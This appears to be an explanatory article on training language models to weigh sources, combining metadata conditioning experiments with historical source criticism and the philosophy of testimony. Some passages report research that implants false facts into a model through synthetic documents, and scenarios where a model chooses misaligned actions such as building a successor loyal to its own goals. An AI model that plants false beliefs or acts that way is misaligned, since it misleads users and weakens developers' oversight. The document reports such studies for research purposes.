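# Teaching language models to weigh their sources: what historians, philosophers and training experiments show

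## How training treats the sources of its text

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text. Its developers gather an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the public web, and split them into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. They then adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts each token well from the ones before it. The model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or tax law starts with those documents, as does much of its behavior.

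Training documents vary widely in how much they should be trusted. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of Apple's Tim Cook, who appears online both in biographies and in a meme saying "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Ordinary training treats both as the same kind of sample. Historians and philosophers have criteria for judging testimony (anything a speaker or writer tells others), and even a casual reader would check who wrote something. A language model usually cannot, because its developers have discarded that information.

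### Next-token prediction and the missing byline

Write a document as a row of tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\ell(\theta; x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.10 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.02 adds 3.9. Training lowers the total over trillions of tokens by following the gradient, the direction of parameter change that reduces the loss fastest. Nothing in the formula refers to truth: a false sentence costs no more than a true one if the two are equally easy to predict. Nothing refers to an author either, unless a name happens to stand in the text.

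Training often takes no account of where its text came from. Most web corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Hugging Face, which built the FineWeb corpus, describes two versions of the archive. The raw version has the full page code and a record of the request, while the text-only version is the starting point for many datasets. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports that the builders of C4, an influential early corpus, took the text-only version and kept only lines ending in a full stop or similar mark. That removed headings, and the same rule would remove a byline or date on its own line. *CORTEX* (2026) compares the pipelines behind four well-known corpora, FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC, and finds no step for extracting metadata in any of them.

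Much of the information about a text's source can be recovered. *Infini-News* (2026), an archive of 1.3 billion news articles, obtained author, title and publication date by running an existing tool over the raw pages. The web address often survives in a separate column of the dataset, but ordinary training does not show that column to the model. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) took the addresses for its experiments from such a column in FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb.

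Even without a byline, a text's spelling, tone and layout hint at where it came from, and a model that picks up these hints will predict the rest of the document better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) builds on a similar hypothesis, that models learn to simulate the various speakers in their training text because doing so makes the text easier to predict. An experiment with source labels (any text or token attached to a document that gives its origin or quality) therefore compares a model that is given the source with one that can partly guess it.

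### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

A developer who wants to treat documents differently depending on their source has three main options. Filtering removes documents, data weighting makes some count more than others, and metadata conditioning keeps every document but puts a source label in front of it.

One formula covers filtering and weighting:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \lambda_i \, \ell(\theta; x_i)$$

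Each document $x_i$ has a weight $\lambda_i$. Ordinary training gives all documents the same weight. *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that filtering restricts the weights to 0 and 1. Weighting allows any number from zero upwards. In practice, developers tend to set weights for whole groups of documents. The mixing method in *Olmix* (2026), which the makers of the open Olmo 3 models used, assigns each group a share of the training budget. If the budget is a trillion tokens, a group with a 5 per cent share supplies 50 billion of them.

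On average, showing a source more often and multiplying its loss push the parameters in the same direction. But showing a source more often brings in more of its text, while a larger multiplier amplifies the effect of the text already sampled, including its noise. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Data Schedule*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, with seven parts general-knowledge text to one part mathematics. Doubling the relative weight on the mathematics loss, with the token proportions unchanged, raised the score on a test of school mathematics from 27.67 to 38.59 per cent. The general-knowledge score also rose slightly, from 31.40 to 32.27.

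Conditioning changes what stands behind the bar in the loss. If $m$ is the source label,

$$\ell(\theta; x \mid m) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid m, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The training loss still covers only the document's own tokens, so the model receives the label but isn't trained to predict it. Gao and colleagues chose this because training on the label tokens slightly hurt performance in preliminary runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters whose training included the label in the loss for roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, then excluded it on the theory that the model had learned to use it by then. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) also tested placing the label after the document, so that the model learns to predict it from the text.

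Suppose the collection contains the Tim Cook joke, posted on a humour forum, and that it splits into five tokens. With invented figures for the loss on each token, the options look like this:

| What the developer does | What the model receives | What the document adds to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | Tim · doesn · 't · cook · anymore | 6.0 + 5.0 + 0.1 + 4.0 + 2.0 = 17.1 |
| Filters it out | nothing | 0 |
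| Gives it half weight | the same five tokens | 0.5 × 17.1 = 8.55 |
| Puts a source label in front | source · : · humour · forum · Tim · doesn · 't · cook · anymore | 0 for the label; 5.5 + 4.5 + 0.1 + 3.0 + 1.5 = 14.6 for the rest |

Giving the joke half weight halves its contribution to the gradient that updates the parameters. Adding the label trains the model to get better at continuing text that follows "humour forum". The same parameters also produce predictions for unlabelled text, and how much those predictions change depends on the training process. The label also lowers the loss by making a joke less surprising, which has nothing to do with reliability. Real web addresses mix even more kinds of information. Fan and colleagues observe that the site's name usually indicates format and quality, while the rest of the address often summarises the page.

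Filtering and weighting change which documents a model learns from, or how much of each it sees. Conditioning keeps both the same and adds a label giving each document's source, so researchers can test whether the label changes what the model learns from the same documents. The experiment compares two models trained on the same text, one with labels and one without, and gives neither a label during the test. For the test to be fair, the labelled model must also have some practice on unlabelled text. Gao and colleagues provide this in a final unlabelled stretch of training called a cooldown, while Fan and colleagues leave the label empty for a tenth of the corpus throughout training.

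### What weighing a source can mean

Discounting a source, such as an unreliable forum, could mean three things. The model might believe the forum's claims less, so that when asked about the subject later, without a label identifying the source, it does not repeat the forum's falsehoods as fact. It might imitate the forum's style less, and write without the sarcasm or abuse. Or the finished model might discount a forum post only when someone pastes it into the prompt or a search tool retrieves it, giving it less credence than it would give an encyclopedia. This last ability does not require the model's parameters to change as it reads.

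Text that is worth believing is not always worth imitating, and vice versa. A foul-mouthed post can give the right fix for a leaking boiler, and a courteous press release may be unreliable.

Some experiments already show that a model's tendency to repeat a text is separate from its belief in the content. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied synthetic document finetuning, which is further training on machine-written documents that all assume some chosen fact. The team trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 such documents per fact, and the facts were usually false. They put a short tag before each document, left the tag out of the loss, and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages. These steps mostly stopped the model from bringing up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions, but it still treated the fact as true when the subject arose.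 Because the tag and the web pages were added together, the comparison does not show how much the tag itself contributed. The team also tried asserting the false fact in the prompt, without any training. The model used the fact in its tasks but often abandoned it when challenged.

Source labels added at the time of use can blur the distinction between a model's manner and what it takes to be true. Gao and colleagues put site names in front of prompts given to a model trained with such labels. Wikipedia's name made the model's text less toxic, which is a change in manner. On a common-sense quiz, the model answered 60.9 per cent of questions correctly when given the name of a trivia site and 53.6 per cent when given the name of an anonymous message board notorious for offensive content. The model could be producing the sort of answer found on each site, so the quiz result doesn't establish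 that it trusts the trivia site more. The result also leaves open what the model takes to be true when nobody names a site.

### Beliefs, values and dispositions

Philosophers dispute whether a program can believe anything. Experimenters mostly avoid the question by asking whether a claim functions in the model as a belief would. In this sense, a model internalises a document if it treats the content as true when answering later questions. Repeating a sentence on request is weak evidence of that, and Slocum and colleagues built a tougher set of tests.

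One group of tests checks whether a model applies an implanted claim in tasks that don't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450 degrees Fahrenheit (the usual figure is 350) has to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's equipment budget. Another group checks whether the model maintains the claim when challenged. The experimenters tell the model that its training included something false, or have a second model argue against the claim for four turns. They also examine the model's internal activity with linear probes, simple classifiers meant to distinguish true statements from false ones, to see whether the model represents the implanted claim as it does true ones. Plausible falsehoods often passed all these tests, but blatant ones gave mixed results. A model trained on an inverse-cube law of gravity applied it to physics problems, but identified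 it as the error when asked to criticise a passage containing it. A model's belief in a claim seems to be a matter of degree, which a single quiz question can't measure.

A disposition is a tendency to act or answer in a certain way across situations, and a value is a priority that shows in such choices, such as honesty over kindness. Researchers measure both by offering choices, because neither is a claim that could be true or false. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. One action was tempting but misaligned (contrary to what the system's developers intend), such as designing a successor loyal to the model's own goals. They asked every question in eight formats, covering both orders of the answers. Minder and colleagues used an existing set of dilemmas. In one, an AI system finds fabricated results in the trial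 of a life-saving drug and must choose between reporting them and keeping the drug available. From many such choices, they ranked each model's priorities among 16 values using Elo scores, the rating system of chess. Because models sometimes decline to choose, Minder and colleagues inferred preferences from the probability assigned to each option.

Such questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, but they record only the answers a model selects. Tice and colleagues present theirs as a measure of how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave, and an agent with real tools might behave differently.

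Beliefs and dispositions also influence each other. Tice and colleagues generated stories, articles and lectures about AI systems behaving well or badly to use as training documents. Adding documents about good behaviour, at about 1 per cent of the training data, cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 per cent in a model with no post-training. Descriptions of how AI systems act therefore gave the model a tendency to act that way. Labelling a document as fiction might well stop a model from believing the events in it without changing this effect.

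### Pretraining, midtraining and post-training

Developers train a model in stages, and a label can enter at any of them. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) gives unusually full figures for an open model with 375 billion parameters. In pretraining, which supplied most of its knowledge and used most of the computing, the model learned to predict the next token in 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other material. Midtraining used the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully. In post-training, the developers used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the outcomes, and updates make successful attempts more likely. They finished by training the model on worked examples of good behaviour.

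*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term "midtraining" has no standard definition. Minder and colleagues use it for the last part of pretraining, while Tice and colleagues use it for a separate stage of 50 billion tokens after the first 500 billion.

People use an assistant only after later stages of training, which may have removed an effect found in the pretrained model. Later training can destroy what a model learned earlier. When Li and colleagues taught a model mathematics first and general knowledge afterwards, its mathematics score fell by 17.74 points, to 0.76 per cent. However, that experiment tested a skill and switched the training material abruptly. There are reasons to expect dispositions to last better. Pretraining covers far more situations than post-training does, and on the hypothesis about simulated speakers, post-training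 largely selects and blends characters that the model has already learned. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It found that internal directions corresponding to character traits appear very early in pretraining and still steer the finished model, although each post-training stage changes how the traits show.

Behavioural results are more mixed. Tice and colleagues trained one model on stories of well-behaved AI and another on stories of misbehaving AI, then gave both the same post-training as an untreated model. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good behaviour made misaligned choices 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the untreated model, so the stories still had an effect. But the model trained on misbehaviour, which was worse than the untreated model before post-training, was better than it afterwards.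 Minder and colleagues inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of their pretraining documents and found that the benefit shrank when the post-training examples did not match the character in those reflections.

Researchers also disagree about how early in training such text must be added. Tice and colleagues got most of the gain by adding stories only in the last tenth of training. Minder and colleagues found that adding reflections only at the end did not change the model's ranking of values. They measured the advantage of starting from the first token as fewer risky choices in the dilemmas, and it grew from about 4 percentage points to 19 as they moved to a larger model and more data. The two teams used different documents and different tests, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

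## How historians and philosophers judge testimony

Researchers need a standard for weighing sources well before they can tell whether source labels help a model do it. Historians have the most practical one. They cannot rerun the events they study and depend on what other people wrote down. Langlois and Seignobos (1904), in *Introduction to the Study of History*, therefore compare them to a chemist who knows his experiments only from his laboratory boy's reports. Philosophers have worked on the more basic question of what entitles anyone to believe something because somebody else said it.

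### Source criticism

Historians call their procedure source criticism. Langlois and Seignobos, who taught at the Sorbonne, divide it into two stages in their manual for students. In external criticism, the historian establishes who wrote a document, when and where, whether copyists have altered it, and which parts the author took from someone else. In internal criticism, the historian examines the content to work out what the author meant, whether they believed it, and whether they were in a position to know.

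The name on a document creates only a presumption about who wrote it. Historians check it against the handwriting, the language, the formulas customary in official papers and the facts mentioned, and most forgers get one of these wrong. *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, an unfinished book on method by the French medievalist Marc Bloch, tells of Vrain-Lucas, who sold the mathematician Michel Chasles forged letters in which Pascal stated the law of gravitation before Newton. An English scholar objected that the letters relied on astronomical measurements made years after Pascal's death. Vrain-Lucas then produced letters in which Galileo supplied the data. In one, dated 1641, Galileo complained that writing tired his eyes, although he had been blind since late 1637, so Vrain-Lucas forged another letter to explain this. Bloch describes that last letter differently in *Critique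 historique et critique du témoignage* (1950), a speech he gave at a school prize-giving in July 1914. In the speech's version Galileo had been pretending to be blind, whereas in the book's he had only just lost his sight. Vrain-Lucas may have forged both letters, or Bloch may have misremembered one.

External criticism also covers copying. Copyists who work independently do not make the same mistakes in the same places, so shared mistakes point to a shared original, and historians use them to draw family trees of manuscripts. Suppose that eighteen of twenty surviving copies give one wording of a sentence and two give another. If seventeen of the eighteen descend from the other one, their wording has a single witness, and the historian has to choose between the wordings on their merits rather than by counting copies. Similarly, three chroniclers who agree about an event count as one witness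 if two of them copied the third. Einhard, who wrote in the ninth century, described Charlemagne partly in phrases that Suetonius had used of the emperor Augustus, and Bloch remarks that there is no longer any witness for those phrases.

For internal criticism, Langlois and Seignobos drew up two sets of questions a historian can ask about any statement. The first set concerns good faith, such as whether the author stood to gain, took sides for a party or a church, wanted to look important, had to please a public, touched up the story for literary effect, or was completing an official form that left no room for what really happened. The second set concerns accuracy. The historian asks whether the author could see and hear, whether he was paying attention, whether he wrote at once or years later, and whether one person could have observed the thing he reports. Nobody observes the customs of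 a whole people or the number of dead in a battle, so an author who reports such things has generalised, added up or guessed.

Historians ask these questions of each statement separately, because the same author may be right about a date and wrong about a motive. Bloch even wrote that there are no good witnesses, only good and bad testimony. A doctor who visits a patient every day is credible about the patient's condition but much less so about the bedroom furniture, which he has hardly looked at.

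According to Langlois and Seignobos, a statement is more credible when there is some reason why its author would not have made it if it were false. He may have damaged his own cause by saying it, or his readers could easily have caught him out. He may have mentioned it in passing with nothing at stake, or it may have contradicted everything he expected. Even these signs can mislead. King Charles IX of France said that he had organised the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, which looks like a confession but was a false boast. A confident manner does not make a statement more credible, since a practised liar has more of it than an honest man in doubt, and vivid detail adds little.

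In this system, a single statement cannot establish a fact, however good it is. The historian looks for a second observer, because accurate observations agree with each other and errors tend not to. Two accounts are most convincing when they differ in most respects but agree on a few points. Two accounts of Waterloo that match phrase for phrase suggest copying. When witnesses contradict each other, averaging their claims doesn't help. If one neighbour says that two and two make four and another says five, the average is four and a half, which is also wrong.

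Modern manuals have kept most of this. *From Reliable Sources* (2001), by the historians Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier, still teaches students to examine a document's origin and originality, then the observer's competence, and then their trustworthiness. The book expresses more doubt than the Sorbonne manual that this method leads to scientific fact.

### A night crossing of the Danube

Bloch's favourite example, which he used in both the speech and the book, comes from the memoirs of General Marbot, an officer in Napoleon's army. Marbot writes that on the night of 7 May 1809 he crossed the flooded Danube to the enemy's bank in a small boat, seized some Austrian soldiers from their camp and brought them back. Two other writers, General Pelet and the Count de Ségur, tell much the same story.

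A historian first asks how many independent witnesses there are. Ségur had read Pelet and did little more than copy him. Pelet's account looks independent because he wrote it before Marbot composed his memoirs, but the two were friends, and Marbot loved to talk about his exploits. Bloch concludes that Pelet heard the story from Marbot himself, which would leave Marbot as the only independent witness. Nobody recorded the conversation, so this is an inference, but it is safer than assuming that Pelet had another informant.

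The memoirist had good reason to invent that story, because it served his reputation. He also wrote it down long afterwards and was known for tall tales. None of this makes the story false, since some men who boast in their memoirs really did what they describe.

Outside evidence refutes Marbot's story. The orders, march logs and reports of both armies show that the Austrian corps was on the other side of the river that night, so there was no Austrian camp where Marbot says he found one. Napoleon's correspondence shows that the flood had not yet begun on 8 May. On 30 June 1809, less than two months after the supposed exploit, Marbot applied to Marshal Berthier for promotion and carefully listed his services, but left out the crossing. Bloch then compares two explanations. Either both headquarters and the emperor were wrong about their own operations and Marbot, out of modesty, left a real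 exploit out of his application for promotion, or Marbot made up the story.

The records deserve more belief than the memoir because clerks wrote them on the day, for the practical purpose of moving troops, and had no stake in Marbot's fame. Their official status is not a reason to prefer them, and on another subject, such as the number of enemy dead, the same headquarters might be less reliable than Marbot.

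### Historians and students read the same documents

Educated people can read well without picking up this habit. In *Historical Problem Solving*, Wineburg (1991) asked eight historians and eight high-school seniors to think aloud as they examined documents and pictures about the Battle of Lexington, the opening clash of the American Revolution. The eight documents included eyewitness accounts, newspaper reports, a passage from a school textbook and an extract from a novel. Each participant also ranked the documents by trustworthiness as historical sources.

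A companion article, Wineburg's *On the Reading of Historical Texts* (1991), describes the participants. The students were strong, with a mean score of 1227 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. They had studied history for four years and outscored a national sample on questions from a standard history examination. Six of the historians had doctorates and two were finishing theirs, but only four specialised in American history.

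The historians ranked the textbook last, below the novel. Eyewitnesses on both sides contradict its claim that a handful of farmers "stood their ground" before the British troops. The historians also noticed how its wording steers the reader. The colonists are first farmers, then "rebels" in quotation marks and finally patriots, while the killing is an "atrocity". No student remarked on the change of names. One of the best students, with perfect grades, ranked the textbook first and said it was "just reporting the facts".

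Knowledge of the period does not explain the difference, because a medievalist among the historians who could answer only a third of a short quiz on the Revolution read the documents much as the specialists did. In one document, Joseph Warren, head of the Massachusetts Provincial Congress, wrote to Benjamin Franklin in London days after the battle. The medievalist saw that Warren was professing loyalty to the king while blaming the king's government. A specialist in Native American history, who knew the colonial period well, added that Warren's phrase about "sister colonies" was also an appeal to the other colonies to hold together. Both historians were asking what Warren wanted the letter to achieve. The students could summarise the documents and draw inferences from them, but seldom asked that question. They also settled on an interpretation quickly, while the historians kept second-guessing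 theirs.

The study had only sixteen participants, and its rankings measure agreement with professional practice, not accuracy in separating true claims from false ones. The students also had some reason to trust textbooks, which are usually right about facts such as the boiling point of water. Their mistake was to trust a passage because it came from a textbook, without examining the passage itself. Later work suggests that this weakness is common. Waring and Cowgill, in *Historical Thinking*, partly repeated the study with teachers in place of historians and found that both the teachers and the students fell short in analyzing sources. The result is a reason not to treat a language model's reading comprehension as a proxy for its ability to evaluate sources.

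### When another person's word is enough

A historian can spend a month examining one letter, but most people usually believe what they are told, whether it is the news or their own date of birth. Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony* that philosophers on nearly all sides accept testimony as a source of knowledge, perhaps the only one that could give people the breadth of knowledge they seem to have. They disagree about what makes it reasonable to believe testimony.

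David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), treated testimony as evidence like any other. He argued that people rely on it because experience has shown that reports usually match the facts, and that their trust should vary with that experience. He considered testimony suspect when witnesses contradicted one another, were few or of doubtful character, had an interest in the matter, or spoke with hesitation or too much vehemence. Later historians asked similar questions of their sources. Philosophers call Hume's position reductionism because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference.

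The best-known objection, made in C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony* (1992), is that nobody has made the observations Hume needs. Each person has checked only a small part of what others have told them, and much of that checking relied on maps, calendars and reference books, which are also testimony. If Hume meant mankind's experience rather than the individual's, his argument is circular, because each person knows of mankind's experience only through reports. Reductionists reply that a hearer needs only grounds for believing a particular speaker on a particular subject, not proof that testimony is generally reliable. Peter Lipton, for instance, suggested that a hearer may infer that a statement is true when its truth best explains why the speaker made it.

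Thomas Reid argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe what they hear. If belief had to wait for evidence of reliability, he reasoned, small children would be the most sceptical of people and would grow more trusting with age, but the reverse happens. Coady added that if a community's reports bore no relation to the facts, neither visitors nor its own children could work out what its words meant, so it could hardly have a language for making reports at all. On this view, a hearer may believe a speaker by default, without first collecting evidence in the speaker's favour.

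Critics object that this default makes hearers gullible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives that worry as one of the main motives for reductionism. Even if most statements in a language must be true, a particular advertiser's may be false. Defenders of the default answer that it no longer applies once the hearer has a defeater, a reason to think that the statement is false or the speaker unreliable. Coady's view would not oblige anyone to go on believing Marbot after reading the army records. It might permit someone who had read only Marbot to believe him, and critics still object to that.

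One of those critics, Elizabeth Fricker, argued in "Against Gullibility" (1994) that a hearer must monitor the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence, and believe only if the speaker passes. The hearer may do this without conscious thought. Opponents answer that such monitoring is hard to tell from default trust, that children cannot do it, and that people do it badly. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo reviewed lie-detection experiments in 2006 and found that people distinguished lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Fricker grants that children begin with simple trust, but holds that adults have learned enough about human motives and abilities to do better. A tourist asking a passer-by for directions knows nothing about that person, but does know that residents tend to know their streets and rarely gain by misdirecting strangers. The 54 per cent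 figure is evidence against judging speakers by their faces and voices, which the Sorbonne manual had already dismissed as an illusion, but it is much weaker evidence against considering what a speaker could know and would want.

Jennifer Lackey, in *Learning from Words* (2008), concluded that learning from testimony depends on both the speaker and the hearer. The speaker's statement must be reliable, and the hearer must have some positive reason to accept it. To support the first condition, she describes a man who has excellent reasons to trust a friend. The friend, mistaken for once, vouches for a stranger who is a poor witness. It is reasonable for the man to believe the stranger, but he does not gain knowledge when the stranger happens to be right. For the second condition, she imagines someone who finds what looks like a diary written by a being from another planet and believes it, with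 no idea whether such beings tell the truth, keep diaries or write satire. That belief is unreasonable even if the diary is accurate.

Lackey also separates the reliability of a statement from the beliefs of the person who makes it. A teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds, but teaches it correctly from good sources, can give her pupils knowledge she lacks. Some philosophers accommodate such cases by requiring that the first speaker in the chain know the matter other than by testimony. They include Michael Dummett, Paul Faulkner and Fricker, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony*. Historians have a similar rule that an intermediary's account is worth only as much as the original observation.

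Defenders of the default view object to Lackey that infants learn from their parents without having reasons to trust them. She replies that an infant too young to have such reasons is also too young to notice defeaters. The default view relies on defeaters to prevent gullibility, so it has the same difficulty.

These positions differ most sharply over an anonymous text with nothing suspicious in it. Reid and Coady would let a reader believe it for now. Hume and Fricker would want some reason to believe it first, though the type of text or the plausibility of its content might supply one. The historians Langlois and Seignobos are stricter than any of the philosophers. They write that a document whose author, place and date are all completely unknown is "good for nothing". When a language model is trained on pages without bylines, many of those pages come close to that description. But refusing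 belief can also lead to error, and the two historians mock Père Hardouin, a scholar so suspicious that he attributed the works of Virgil and Horace to medieval monks.

### Choosing between experts

Monitoring is hardest when the speaker knows far more than the hearer. Alvin Goldman took up this case in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), where a layperson faces two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence that the layperson can use:

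- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- whether other experts agree with one of them
- what people qualified to judge expertise think of them, including through degrees and accreditation
- signs of interest or bias
- their track records

Each way of judging between two experts has a weakness. A layperson cannot check a technical premise but can see that one side keeps answering objections and the other keeps ignoring them. The side that answers may know more, or may only be more practised at debating. To rely on credentials, the layperson has to trust whoever awards them. Looking at the experts' interests may not settle the matter, because both may have them. Goldman thought track records especially promising because a claim that only experts can assess may later become one that anybody can check. For example, anyone can check a predicted eclipse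 by looking up on the day, though few people can calculate the date.

Agreement among experts raises the same problem as Pelet and Ségur. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The number of followers adds no evidence that he is right, because they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong.

### Counting witnesses

Probability theory makes that point exact. Write $H$ for a claim and $E$ for a witness's report that it is true. Bayes' rule, in terms of odds, is

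$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9, and the witness would report it with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 8, so the report raises the odds to 8 to 9, which is a probability of 8/17, or about 0.47.

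A second, independent witness of the same quality multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 64 to 9, a probability of 0.88. If the second witness copied the first, the second report was certain to appear whether the claim was true or false, so its likelihood ratio, given the first report, is 1, and the probability stays at 0.47.

Real cases often fall in between, because nobody knows whether the second writer had read the first. Suppose that he copies blindly with probability $c$ and otherwise reports independently. Once the first report exists, the likelihood ratio of the second is

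$$\frac{c + 0.8(1-c)}{c + 0.1(1-c)}$$

| Chance that the second witness copied | Likelihood ratio of the second report | Probability of the claim after both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.3 | 0.79 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.6 | 0.59 |
| certain | 1 | 0.47 |

Even a small chance that one witness copied the other makes the second report much weaker evidence. This supports the historians' rule that agreement proves little until someone has shown that the witnesses are independent. A reader who mistakes one report and four copies of it for five independent witnesses will arrive at a probability of 0.9997, when the evidence justifies 0.47.

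A copy adds evidence when the copyist is more likely to repeat a true report than a false one. If an editor would reprint nine in ten true reports but only three in ten false ones, the likelihood ratio is 3, and a reprint raises the probability that the report is true from 0.47 to 0.73. Goldman's argument accounts for such cases, because it counts a follower's agreement to the extent that the follower would have noticed if the leader had been wrong.

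Witnesses who have never read each other's accounts can also fail to be independent. Bloch cites the trial of the Templars, a medieval order of knights. Prisoners from different houses confessed to identical blasphemies when the same inquisitor questioned them, while prisoners from a single house gave differing confessions to different inquisitors. The inquisitor was evidently supplying the answers. A shared prejudice can have the same effect. Langlois and Seignobos observe that thousands of eyewitnesses have sworn to seeing the devil, whereas no contemporary left any record of seeing the Athenian ruler Pisistratus, whose existence no historian doubts. People who already expected to meet the devil would have reported him whether or not he was there, so each report had a likelihood ratio close to 1.

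A claim about the devil also starts with a much lower prior probability. With a prior of 0.001, two independent witnesses with likelihood ratios of 8 raise the probability only to 0.06, and four such witnesses raise it to 0.80. Hume used the same reasoning against miracles. Its well-known weakness is that a prior can reflect narrow experience, as in an old story, repeated in the Sorbonne manual, about a king of Siam who refused to believe in ice.

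The likelihood ratio also explains why historians value an admission. If a general would report a real victory with probability 0.95 and claim a false one with probability 0.5, his announcement has a ratio of 1.9 and raises a prior of 0.1 only to 0.17. If he would admit a real defeat half the time but invent one with probability 0.01, his admission has a ratio of 50 and raises the same prior to 0.85. The same reasoning applies to silence. If a reader gives Marbot's crossing an even chance, and a man seeking promotion would omit a genuine exploit of that kind only once in twenty times, the omission alone lowers the probability to below 5 per cent.

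### Seven criteria

The historians' questions, Goldman's list and the arithmetic reduce to seven criteria. Langlois and Seignobos and Bloch supply an example of trouble with each.

| Criterion | Question | Example of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Does the text come from the author, place and date that it bears? | A "twelfth-century" charter is on paper, when every known original of the period is on parchment. |
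| Access to the facts | Could the author observe the matter, or learn of it from someone who did? | A subordinate narrates the secret discussions of a council. |
| Competence | Could the author understand and record it correctly? | A medieval annalist, with little feel for numbers, gives the size of an army. |
| Candour | Did the author want to tell the truth? | A lord frees a serf "out of charity", and the bill for the serf's freedom survives. |
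| Purpose of the text | What was the text for, and did that shape its content? | A man signs a letter with assurances of deep respect. |
| Independence | Did the sources avoid copying each other or a common original? | Several newspapers print the same correspondent's report. |
| Corroboration | Do independent sources agree? | Historians know the wars of the Medes from Herodotus alone. |

The first five determine a single source's likelihood ratio, or how much it is worth as evidence. Independence determines whether a reader may multiply the ratios of several sources, and corroboration is what the reader gains by doing so. Purpose is listed separately because a text can mislead even when its writer is candid. For example, a reader could mistake a novel for fact, or take literally the line that Tim Cook "doesn't cook anymore", though neither writer was trying to deceive anyone.

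A track record is evidence of competence and candour, often the best available, rather than an eighth criterion. If a checker finds that a newspaper affirmed 80 of 100 claims that proved true and 10 of 100 that proved false, its likelihood ratio is 8, meaning it was eight times as likely to affirm a true claim as a false one. Such counts also protect speakers from a listener's prejudice about their sex or accent, a wrong that the philosopher Miranda Fricker named testimonial injustice.

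But an overall score does not show which of the two qualities failed. A careless reporter who makes mistakes on every subject could have the same score as a company's press office that is accurate about everything except the safety of its product, but a reader should treat them very differently. The score is also a poor guide to subjects that nobody has checked, and it no longer applies if the name passes to new owners, which raises the question of authenticity again. A single reliability grade for a whole website has the same limits, and it ignores the historians' advice to judge each statement separately.

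### Whether moral testimony is different

All the cases so far concern facts. F. York Powell, in his preface to the English edition of Langlois and Seignobos, limits the historian's work to facts. Historians may decide whether Napoleon did what his enemies accused him of at Jaffa, he writes, but they should leave it to others to judge whether he was right or wrong. Developers who train a model to have values must also deal with questions of right and wrong, and philosophers disagree about whether one person can adopt a moral view on another's word.

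Those who doubt moral testimony begin from cases where relying on it seems odd, in a way that trusting someone about a train time does not. Alison Hills, in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), describes Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat. Eleanor realises that it raises moral issues, asks a friend whom she knows to be reliable, is told that it is wrong and does not look into it further. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but Eleanor lacks understanding, because she cannot say why it is wrong or work out what follows for leather or fishing. Hills thinks that acting well depends on being able to do so.

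Sarah McGrath has raised a different difficulty, about calibration. People can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but they have no independent way to check whether a moral adviser is right. They have only their own moral judgement, which is itself in doubt. A moral adviser's track record therefore tends to measure how often the adviser agrees with the person doing the checking.

On the other side, Karen Jones, in "Second-Hand Moral Knowledge" (1999), describes a man living in a housing cooperative who fails to notice sexist behaviour that the women there notice readily. He learns that they are better judges than he is and takes their word, which seems wiser than relying on judgement he knows to be poor. Paulina Sliwa, in "In Defense of Moral Testimony" (2012), points out that people often ask friends for moral advice, particularly when they suspect that self-interest is biasing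 their own view. She argues that when relying on moral testimony seems odd, it is because the person asking ought to have known already, not because relying on testimony is wrong. An optimist can also answer Hills that people often need to act before they understand, as when children are told that cruelty is wrong well before they can explain why.

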